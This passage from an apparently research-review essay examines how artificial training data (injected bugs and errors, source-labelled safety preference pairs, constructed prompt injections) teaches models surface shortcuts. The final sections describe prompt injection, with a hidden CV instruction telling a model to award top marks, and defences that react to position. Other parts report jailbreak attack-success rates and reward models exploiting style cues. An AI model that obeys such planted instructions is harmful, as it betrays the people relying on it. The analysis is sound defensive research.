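Changing the negatives gave stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues measured preference on a scale from −1 (only machine-written passages in the top five) to 1 (only human-written ones). A retriever trained only on in-batch negatives, which are passages marked as relevant to other queries, averaged −0.023, while one trained only on mined negatives averaged −0.109. But the in-batch retriever also ranked passages less accurately, and the researchers acknowledge that changing the negatives changes their difficulty.

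They then looked for the cause of the preference in the embeddings. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of the machine-written and human-written versions of 1,100 passages, and removed that direction from every embedding. They tested this on five datasets, computing the correction for each one without using its own passages. Between 10% and 67% of the original preference remained, depending on the retriever. The retrievers had therefore encoded something related to whether a person or a machine wrote the passage, and this affected their rankings.

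Researchers could use the same paired passages to test Zhang and colleagues' explanation. If a retriever has learned to reject generated negatives by their style, it should favour the human-written version of each pair, which is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found.

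## Injected errors in code and reasoning compared with real ones

Real bugs are much scarcer than the irrelevant passages that search researchers can mine. An open-source project's history keeps the code from before and after each bug fix, but these fixes are too few to train a large detector from scratch. Developers therefore usually train detectors on correct code with bugs injected into it. They can still use the real bugs to check what the detector has learned.

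### Detectors trained on injected bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that earlier detectors were more than 90% accurate on injected bugs but had a precision below 10% on real repositories, meaning that more than nine in ten of their warnings there were false alarms.

The researchers studied three kinds of mistake in Python code: using the wrong variable, using the wrong operator (such as "!=" for "=="), and swapping two arguments of a function. For each kind, they collected about 150,000 functions from projects in which they had found no real bugs. A program then copied each function and made one change of that kind in the copy, picked at random from all the possible ones. A random change may not resemble a mistake a programmer would make.

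To find out why such detectors fail, He and colleagues tested one on three sets of code. It was close to perfect on a set of 336 injected variable mistakes and 336 correct functions. When they replaced the injected bugs with 336 real ones, precision fell by 7 points and recall, the share of bugs caught, fell by 56. They then added correct functions until there were about 183 for every bug, and precision dropped to 3%.

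Most of the lost precision came from real bugs being rare. A detector trained only on injected bugs caught 35.4% of the real ones with a precision of 3.4%, which means it flagged about 5.4% of correct functions. With equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, its precision would have been about 87%. Even if it had caught every real bug in the full set, its precision would have been only 9%. A precision below 10% is thus poor evidence that a detector has learned to recognise the injector. The drop in recall is better evidence, because recall does not depend on how rare bugs are.

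### Adding a second phase with real bugs

He and colleagues then trained detectors in two phases. The first phase used the injected bugs and an equal number of correct functions. The second used a few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of correct functions, to teach the detector what real bugs look like and how uncommon they are. For comparison, they trained a version with injected bugs in place of the real ones in the second phase, keeping the same imbalance. The counts below are calculated from their precision and recall figures, with the larger ones rounded.

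| Training | Wrong variable: bugs found (of 336) | False alarms | Wrong operator: bugs found (of 491) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 119 | 3,350 | 241 | 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | 139 |
| Both, mixed in one phase | 81 | 1,350 | 204 | 1,370 |
| Injected, then rare injected | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Injected, then rare real | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

Training the detector on data in which bugs are rare removed nearly all the false alarms but also made it miss most bugs. Using real bugs in the second phase recovered some of the lost recall for variables and most of it for operators. The last two rows differ only in whether the bugs in that phase were injected or real, so they are the best evidence that the detector learns something different from each kind.

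The operator result is less impressive than it looks, because only 6 of the 100 operator warnings that He and colleagues checked in other projects were bugs. Another 80 concerned coding style, and 14 were false alarms. Many of the "real bugs" in the training data were style corrections, such as replacing "== None" with "is None", and the detector had learned to recommend them. For swapped arguments, the two-phase detector had no clear advantage once they compared detectors across all warning thresholds.

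Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, measured how often a detector found the exact location of a bug. After training only on injected bugs, their detector located 84% of other injected bugs and 31% of real ones. Further training on about 33,000 real fixes lowered the first figure to 76% and raised the second to 44%. They suggest from this that the detector had "forgotten" some possibly spurious patterns. The further training could also have shifted its predictions towards common kinds of mistake that random injection rarely produces.

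They also injected bugs into code that had once contained a real bug, to test whether the surrounding code explained the difference. Training on these examples raised the score on real bugs only to 33%, so the difference probably came from the bugs themselves.

Some injected changes are harmless, such as replacing "<=" with "!=" where the program behaves the same either way. The changed code is still labelled as buggy in training, much as every edited caption is treated as wrong in hard-negative training. Richter and Wehrheim suggest that this may teach detectors to flag correct code. Their detector flagged 33% of correct functions after training on injected bugs alone, compared with 19% after training on real fixes alone. But the detector trained on real fixes also located only 16% of real bugs, so it may just have given fewer warnings. Neither they nor He and colleagues tested detectors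 on correct code with harmless edits, which would be the hard positives here.

### Newer detectors

Later detectors often combine real and injected bugs. *The Power of Types* (2024) describes studies that mix real bugs into the training data and others that make injected bugs more realistic. SemSeed, for example, makes injected bugs more realistic by extracting patterns from real bugs and applying the one that best suits the program.

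Large language models now review code too, and can look beyond a single function. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated reviewer at OpenAI that can read the whole repository and run code. They gave up some recall for higher precision, because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. By October 2025, it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, and programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 53% of its comments. Trębacz and colleagues do not say whether its training included injected bugs.

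Injected bugs can be easier to find even for a model that has never trained on them. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 general-purpose language models to review the code for 42 hardware designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, nearly all of them accidental errors by other language models, but only 9 of 504 injected ones. Mahmud suggests that an injected bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one is embedded in code that a model generated to look right. The reviewers had no special training on the injector's output, so they probably missed fewer injected bugs because those bugs were easier to find. A trained detector could show a similar gap for the same reason.

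### Injected errors in arithmetic and Sudoku

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried to use injected errors to teach small language models to correct themselves. The idea came from self-driving cars. A car trained only on perfect driving doesn't learn to return to its lane, so developers shift the camera's position during training and teach the car to steer back.

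Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. In the other version's training data, 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors injected at random steps. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. Training rewarded the model for predicting those words and the correction but not the wrong step, so it did not learn to make the errors itself.

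The multiplication errors imitated mistakes that Wu and colleagues had seen models make. Half of the errors in addition steps were missing or unnecessary carries, and the rest changed one or two digits or added a small random number. In Sudoku, half of the injected errors were illegal moves. The other half were moves that the position did not yet force, which counted as errors because the solutions used only forced moves.

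This training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3. To test whether the models had learned to correct themselves, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution right after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model next wrote the admission, and as corrected if the following step was right.

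The study compared injected errors with on-policy errors, which are normally errors made by the model being trained. Here they came from a closely related model, the version trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognised: injected | Recognised: on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

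Even in the last case, where recognition held up best, the share of errors corrected fell from 99% to 40%. These figures don't include false alarms, because Wu and colleagues did not penalise a model for announcing a mistake after a correct step. Qwen2.5's ten-point gain on Sudoku also probably had another source, since the model recognised so few of the on-policy errors.

The injected errors included nearly all of the models' own errors, so missing kinds of error cannot explain the drop in multiplication. To measure the overlap, Wu and colleagues collected 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each model, went back to just before the first error and had the injector produce 10,000 wrong versions of that step. The model's exact error appeared among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3. The injector also produced many of these errors often, with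 more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error in 70% of the Qwen2.5 solutions.

Wu and colleagues didn't run the same check on Sudoku, where the largest drop occurred, so missing types could still have contributed there.

### Why a model might miss its own errors

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. The injector put errors at random steps, whereas a model makes particular errors at the steps it finds difficult. They also considered another explanation, that checking a step is as hard as doing it. This is plausible for multiplication, but in Sudoku a model can check a move against the rules without searching for a better one, and recognition still collapsed. They leave the precise mechanism open.

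The mismatch in context does not by itself explain why a model that has learned to recognise an error at one step would miss it at another. One possibility, which is an inference and not something Wu and colleagues tested, is that the models learned to react to their own surprise. If a model gives step s a probability q(s | c) after the preceding text c, its surprise can be measured as

−log q(s | c).

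An injected error usually has high surprise because the model would have written something else, while a correct step that the model can handle has low surprise. During training, high surprise would therefore be a good sign that an error had just occurred, and the model could learn to write the admission whenever surprise is high. The model's own errors would not trigger this response, because the model writes steps to which it assigns high probability.

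Developers could not find such an artifact by reading the data, because the same wrong sum could be improbable under one model and probable under another. Injecting every type of error would not remove the artifact unless many of the errors happened to match what the model would have written at that point.

One result fits this explanation well. When the models recognised an error without correcting it, they almost always wrote the same wrong step again, and Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model still considered that step the most likely. (They also report that Qwen2.5 repeated the original error in only 25% of its failed corrections in multiplication, which is hard to reconcile with its recognition and correction rates.)

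But surprise can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of on-policy multiplication errors, including many that it could not correct, so it must sometimes have recognised a wrong step without having a better one to compare it with. After training on correct solutions, Llama-3.2 solved only 2% of multiplication problems, so many injected errors must have been in steps it would have got wrong anyway. That should have made surprise a less useful cue, but the gap between injected and on-policy errors was still more than 40 points.

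A simpler possibility is that the models check a step by redoing it. They would then miss exactly the errors they would make again, which would be a limit on their ability and not a shortcut. This explanation fits multiplication better than Sudoku, where a model could detect an illegal move without redoing the step. Sudoku would therefore be the better test of whether models instead flag steps to which they give a low probability. Researchers could record the probability a model gives to each wrong step. If low probability is the cue, the model should miss injected errors it rates as likely and notice its own errors when it rates them as unlikely.

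In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested for another obstacle to self-correction by putting the same wrong answer either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, then measuring how often the model went on to reach the right answer. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the success rate averaged 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models often had the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

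This can't explain the gap that Wu and colleagues found, because both kinds of error in their tests appeared in the model's own solution. Tsui also reports a more relevant result: models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected mistakes when these were presented as someone else's. Explanations based on surprise and on a lack of ability would both predict such low rates.

Much larger models may have the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught more of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. But the two sets contained different bugs, so those in Codex's code may have been harder to catch.

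### CriticGPT

Training on inserted errors worked much better for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built to help people find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

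The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. McAleese and colleagues trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained the GPT-4-based CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would score highly.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier human reviewer had caught. On inserted bugs, programmers preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, but only 62.8% of the time, and they preferred them to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time.

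These are preference rates, so they can't be compared directly with the recognition rates in Wu and colleagues' experiments. A critique may be preferred because it is clearer or more thorough. Better evidence that the inserted bugs were useful comes from critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on critiques of unaltered code. In automated tests, these critics did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The researchers suspect that the programmers agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

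The training task may explain much of the difference. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model could acknowledge every error with the same five words. CriticGPT had to say what was wrong, and the person judging it knew the answer. Just recognising that somebody had altered the code would not earn a good ranking, especially as most training examples contained an inserted bug and the competing critiques all concerned the same code. Noticing where the edit was might help CriticGPT find the bug, but it would still have to explain it.

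The inserted bugs were probably also harder to detect by their style. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, but larger ones did steadily better. On the examples where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they must have been using information the classifier missed.

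CriticGPT was also far larger than the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and it reviewed code presented as someone else's work. Even ChatGPT without this training caught more inserted bugs than the paid programmers, so CriticGPT didn't have to learn what a bug was from the inserted examples. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each matters.

McAleese and colleagues report that one version of CriticGPT, which did not search among several possible critiques before answering, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs people had inserted. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT, apparently because the inserted bugs covered too few types of error.

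The natural bugs were also relatively easy to find, because a person had already caught each one. In a harder test, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to competitive programming problems and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones that were hard to tell apart from them. An early critic did not significantly help people choose between them. It missed subtle mistakes made by a closely related model, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues found, though these problems were also much harder than ordinary code review.

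### Making errors by accident

Developers can avoid injecting errors on purpose by letting a model make mistakes while it tries to do something else. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told a coding agent to add a feature to a program without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed. For a comparison set, they told the agent to introduce bugs deliberately.

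The accidental bugs covered a range of types closer to that of real bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate ones. A model trained on fixes for 1,200 accidental bugs also did about 2% better at repairing real software than models trained on larger sets of other bugs. But this doesn't show that a detector trained on accidental bugs would avoid shortcuts, since the model was learning to repair code already known to be broken. Accidental bugs can also have artifacts. The changes that caused them were about 11 times as long as the changes in a standard collection of real bugs, because each included a whole new feature.

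Wu and colleagues had little success asking language models to imitate mistakes. In early trials, the models often openly acknowledged that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. Using a model's own errors would avoid this, but it requires a way to identify them, and Wu and colleagues had hoped to do without the reinforcement learning that usually accompanies such checking.

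In software, tests can do much of that work. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a system that turns the code left by a model's failed bug repairs into new training problems. *SWE-growth* (2026) instead trains the injector to produce bugs that are more useful to the student model learning to fix them. In one example, the trained injector produced a bug that a stronger teacher model fixed in all four attempts and the student fixed in only two, so the student could learn from the teacher. Such a bug need not resemble a natural one, whereas a failed repair is at least a mistake that the model really made.

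## Safety preference data: safe answers from one model, unsafe answers from another

Developers also do safety training with harmful answers that the model itself gave, pairing each one with a better answer to the same request. The better answer often comes from a different model, so the model in training can tell good answers from bad ones by recognising which model wrote them.

### Preference pairs and DPO

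A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Developers used to train a reward model on such pairs, which learned to score answers, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the language model on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

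L = −log σ(m), with m = β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that its starting version gave, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The constant β, often 0.1, controls how close the model stays to its starting version. The margin m starts at zero and grows as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m), so a pair with a large margin has almost no further effect on training.

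A person or a reward model can judge which answer in each pair is better. It takes less work to always label the answer from the stronger or safer model as preferred. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that one of Intel's datasets does this with answers from GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, where GPT-4's are preferred. *QA-LIGN* (2025) describes a safety baseline in which answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are preferred to those from an uncensored version of the same model. In such source-labelled pairs, knowing which model wrote an answer is enough to know its label.

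In theory, this recipe should still work. Let s(y|x) be the distribution of the stronger model's answers, r(y|x) that of the rejected answers, π the trained model and π₀ the starting model. The loss is lowest when β log(π/π₀) equals log(s/r), up to a constant for each prompt. If the rejected answers come from the starting model and β is 1, the optimum is π = s, so the trained model would write just like the stronger one and refuse the same requests. With β at 0.1, the ideal model would exaggerate the differences between the stronger model and the starting model.

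Real training stops far short of that ideal, and there are many other ways to lower the loss. The margin is summed over all tokens, so a small change to each token's probability is enough. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and β is 0.1. Making each preferred token about 13% more likely and each rejected token about 12% less likely gives a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01. A slight shift in style could do this without changing whether the model refuses.

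### Seven ways to build the pairs

Wang and colleagues tested six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 general and safety examples, then trained it with DPO on preference pairs built in seven ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts.

Three of the methods used source-labelled pairs, in which the rejected answer was the model's own and the preferred one came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the answers that people had preferred in the original dataset. In three other methods, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from the model's own attempts, from a pool of six similar models, or from a pool of eleven that included GPT-4o and larger models. The last method kept the original pairs with their human labels.

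To measure safety, they gave each trained model the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
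| Human-preferred over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Best and worst of six models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| Best and worst of eleven models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
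| Best and worst of own | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |

For every model, the three source-labelled methods did worst and the model's own answers did best. With only 100 prompts, chance could explain a gap as small as Qwen 2's 27% against 30%, but hardly the gaps of at least 29 points between source-labelled pairs and the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern with prompts from a second safety dataset.

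They also built pairs from 10,000 general prompts. Each model's average score on five standard benchmarks then differed by at most two points between methods, and they concluded that the problem was specific to safety. But some scores on individual benchmarks differed by more. Mistral 0.3 scored 47% on MMLU, a test of exam questions, after training on the original pairs and 37% after training on GPT-4o's answers paired with Mistral's own. A higher score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, made up for the loss in the average.

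### What the falling loss and the classifier show

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were learning superficial differences between the sources. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when the preferred answers came from GPT-4o, but fell slowly when the model had written both answers itself. Pairs with large margins have almost no effect on training, so the GPT-4o pairs must have contributed little after those first steps.

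Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Its scores for GPT-4o's answers and the model's own barely overlapped, but its scores for the best and worst of the model's own answers overlapped much more. Across the six models and seven methods, attack success was lowest when the answers were moderately easy for the classifier to separate. The researchers suggest that very separable pairs let a model rely on style, while pairs that are very hard to separate may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

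Easy separation doesn't prove that style was responsible. If GPT-4o refuses a request and the other model complies, a classifier can separate them by the refusal, which is what the developers want the model to learn. A better test would be whether the classifier could still separate the two sources when both had refused. The reported best point rests on only a correlation across seven methods that differ in several other ways.

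A model can learn to tell safe answers from unsafe ones in training without becoming safer, even when one model wrote both. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, applied DPO to a small Portuguese model, using pairs of its own refusals and harmful answers. Training accuracy reached nearly 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. They point out that DPO compares the probabilities of two fixed texts, whereas in ordinary use the first token the model chooses largely determines whether it refuses. A later version trained directly on refusals refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests.

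Wang and colleagues also tried removing particular cues from one set of source-labelled pairs. The attack success rate was 51% before the changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the answers, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance to the prompt. They suspect that subtler cues remained, but the results are also consistent with style not being the cause.

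### What else differed between the methods

Unlike the other methods, the source-labelled ones also assigned labels without checking that the preferred answer was the safer one. All six models had already received some safety training, so some of the rejected answers were probably refusals. DPO would then have trained the models to refuse less. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model chose between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own. Results from that version could have tested this explanation, but their safety tables don't include any.

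The most informative comparison in their table is between the original human-labelled pairs and pairs that kept the human-preferred answers but replaced the rejected ones with the model's own. This replacement raised the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%, so the preferred answers themselves can't explain the failure. This result is in tension with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which concludes that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. The replacement both mixed answers from different sources and removed the human comparison, so either change could have caused the increase.

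The same comparison weakens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models learn safety best from their own outputs. The original pairs contained no answers from the models being trained, yet they worked far better than pairs in which those models generated half the answers.

The best method also depends on how safety is measured. Wang and colleagues' appendix includes a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrases. By this measure, the eleven-model pool did at least as well as the model's own answers for all six models, with an average attack success rate of 36% compared with 54%. The three source-labelled methods still did badly, averaging between 77% and 86%. The keyword measure misses refusals in unusual words, but GPT-4o's judgements are also questionable, since it gave the maximum harm score to a vague answer that only listed what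 a hacking script should be able to do.

The tables don't include the models' scores before DPO, so it is unclear whether source-labelled pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

### Changing only the labels

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, separated the source of the answers from the labelling rule, though they measured chat quality, not safety. For each prompt, they took one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. In one version of the data, a reward model chose the preferred answer in each pair. In the other, Gemma's answer was always labelled as preferred. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained models' answers to GPT-4's, after correcting for length.

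| Pairs used for DPO | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both answers from the model itself, reward-model labels | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Both answers from Gemma, reward-model labels | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| One from Gemma and one from Mistral, reward-model labels | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| The same pairs, Gemma always preferred | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Labelling by source instead of by quality nearly halved the smaller model's score. Some of that loss may be due to wrong labels, because the reward model scored Mistral's answer higher about 30% of the time. But the trained models also picked up differences in style, such as Gemma's more frequent use of emojis. These results suggest that source labels can do harm outside safety too, and that Wang and colleagues' general benchmarks may not have detected this harm because they don't measure the quality of open-ended writing.

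*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) provides more direct evidence that DPO can teach a model to favour a source. Its shopping agents chose between products from named retailers. Before DPO, they chose Amazon's product 53.7–62.7% of the time. After DPO, the rate was 78.0–82.5% when Amazon's name had accompanied the preferred answers in training, and 17.7–25.3% when it had accompanied the rejected ones. Balancing the names brought the rates close to 50%. However, a retailer's name is a much more obvious cue than a model's writing style.

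DPO can also exaggerate a small difference in style. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two. After training, the model's average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 to 81.1. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average almost unchanged.

### When source labels work

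The same researchers also got good results with pairs labelled only by source. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the source labels, so the source was a fairly good guide to quality in this case.

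The safety results were less encouraging. The trained model still refused about 96% of plain harmful requests, but its average score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. With the Tülu 3 data it fell to 79.1. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the model may have learned a real difference between its teachers. That explanation doesn't fit their Llama pairs, where the larger teacher was harder to jailbreak but the trained model's score still fell to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts contributed to the drop.

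### Does it help to use a model's own answers?

Several studies found that training on a model's own answers works better, for reasons that need not involve recognising the source. *CroCo* (2026) found that training a multilingual model on pairs generated by another model gained at most 1.7 points, much less than training it on its own pairs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written refusals with refusals that the model wrote under special instructions. In both cases the rejected answers were the model's own. The human refusals made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities, while its own refusals did not, though the report gives no figures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models refused too little.

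Self-generated data also helps in training that uses no rejected answers. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model balanced safety and reasoning better when it learned from a copy of itself with extra safety instructions than when it learned from an external teacher. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also used self-generated data to make models safer while keeping their reasoning competitive. Source recognition can't explain these benefits because the training has no pairs to tell apart. A more likely reason is that imitating unfamiliar text changes more of the model than safety requires.

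*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that removing self-generated examples from a teacher's training lowered general ability but left safety about the same. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern Wang and colleagues found.

A model's own answers are not always the better choice, either. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used the same preference model to label models' own answers and a fixed dataset. On a chat benchmark, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed dataset, while Zephyr gained 5.6 from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed dataset. After training on the fixed dataset, Zephyr gained more from its own answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model benefits first from varied examples and later from high-quality ones. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also describes the two kinds of data as complementary.

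### Style and length in reward models

If a reward model chooses among one model's answers, the answers no longer differ in source, but the reward model may rely on other shortcuts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. An older one chose correctly about half the time when the answers were similar in length, but much more often when the correct answer was longer. Several newer ones had the opposite bias, probably because developers curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers.

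The reward models also favoured or penalised answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation, but this did not work well for writing style. If the same is true of models trained with DPO, simple controls like those Wang and colleagues tried would not be enough to remove a source's style.

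Test sets for reward models can contain such cues too. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that in the safety part of RewardBench 2, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the preferred answer. Refusing may well be right in those cases, so the cue is not purely an artifact, but a reward model could score well by detecting apologies. *SteerRM* (2026) cites another benchmark, RM-Bench, on which many reward models scored close to chance when style no longer indicated the better answer.

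*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing one cue can make a model rely more on others. It cites research in which two methods of reducing length bias also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled errors on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead proposes adding preference pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is the rejected one.

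Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted cue. Each answer is equally likely to be the winner, so the average loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. Training on ties therefore pushes the model to ignore the cue, much as hard positives teach an image-caption model to tolerate harmless edits. A tie has no effect if the model already treats the two answers alike, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest margins, or those they estimate will reduce reliance on the cue most. This worked about as well as adding a larger number of random ties.

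One way to make a tie, a pair of answers of about the same quality, is to alter the unwanted cue in a preferred answer while keeping its quality about the same. This is difficult when nobody knows what the cue is. For safety data from two models, developers could instead pair equally good refusals, one from each model, and label one as preferred at random.

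## Prompt-injection defences that react to position and keywords

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach models which instructions to ignore. Many applications send a language model an instruction along with text from elsewhere, such as an email to summarise. In a prompt injection, somebody hides another instruction in that text and the model follows it. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to give the applicant top marks. The model receives everything as one stream of text, so it has to distinguish instructions that come from a trusted source from those that don't. The target property is therefore lack of authority rather than harmful intent, because an injected instruction can be harmless in itself.

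### Training on constructed attacks

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) divides each input into an instruction and data, separated by reserved markers. A filter removes any copies of those markers from incoming text. *StruQ* fine-tunes models on a public collection of instructions, data and answers. It leaves half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, it appends an unrelated instruction from the same collection to the data, if there is any. The training answer responds only to the original instruction.

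*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) turns such examples into preference pairs for DPO. The preferred answer responds to the original instruction and the rejected answer responds to the injected one. Both answers come from the same collection, so the model can't tell them apart by source. But the prompt contains an artifact, because the injected instruction always comes after the genuine data. Neither method includes hard positives, which here would be prompts with a legitimate instruction in that position. A model could therefore fit the training data by ignoring whichever instruction comes last.

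### Two harmless questions in one prompt

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Mistral with and without these defences. All their prompts were harmless, and each test was meant to vary one surface feature. To test position, they put two unrelated questions from the same benchmark in one prompt. The table shows how often the models gave no identifiable answer on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

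| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

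Li and colleagues call these refusal rates, but they also counted empty replies and replies in which they could not find an answer. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to carry on as if the extra instruction weren't there, rather than refuse it, so in many of the "refusals" the model probably ignored the instruction without saying so.

The undefended models are a weak control because, according to the paper's description of its method, their figures come from questions asked one at a time. In a smaller but fairer comparison, Li and colleagues gave undefended Mistral and its StruQ version the same 173 prompts, each containing five MMLU questions. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards, so the defence caused the omissions, at least in that model.

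### Was the second question in the data field?

StruQ and SecAlign are meant to ignore instructions in the data field. If Li and colleagues put the second question there, the models may have behaved roughly as their developers intended.

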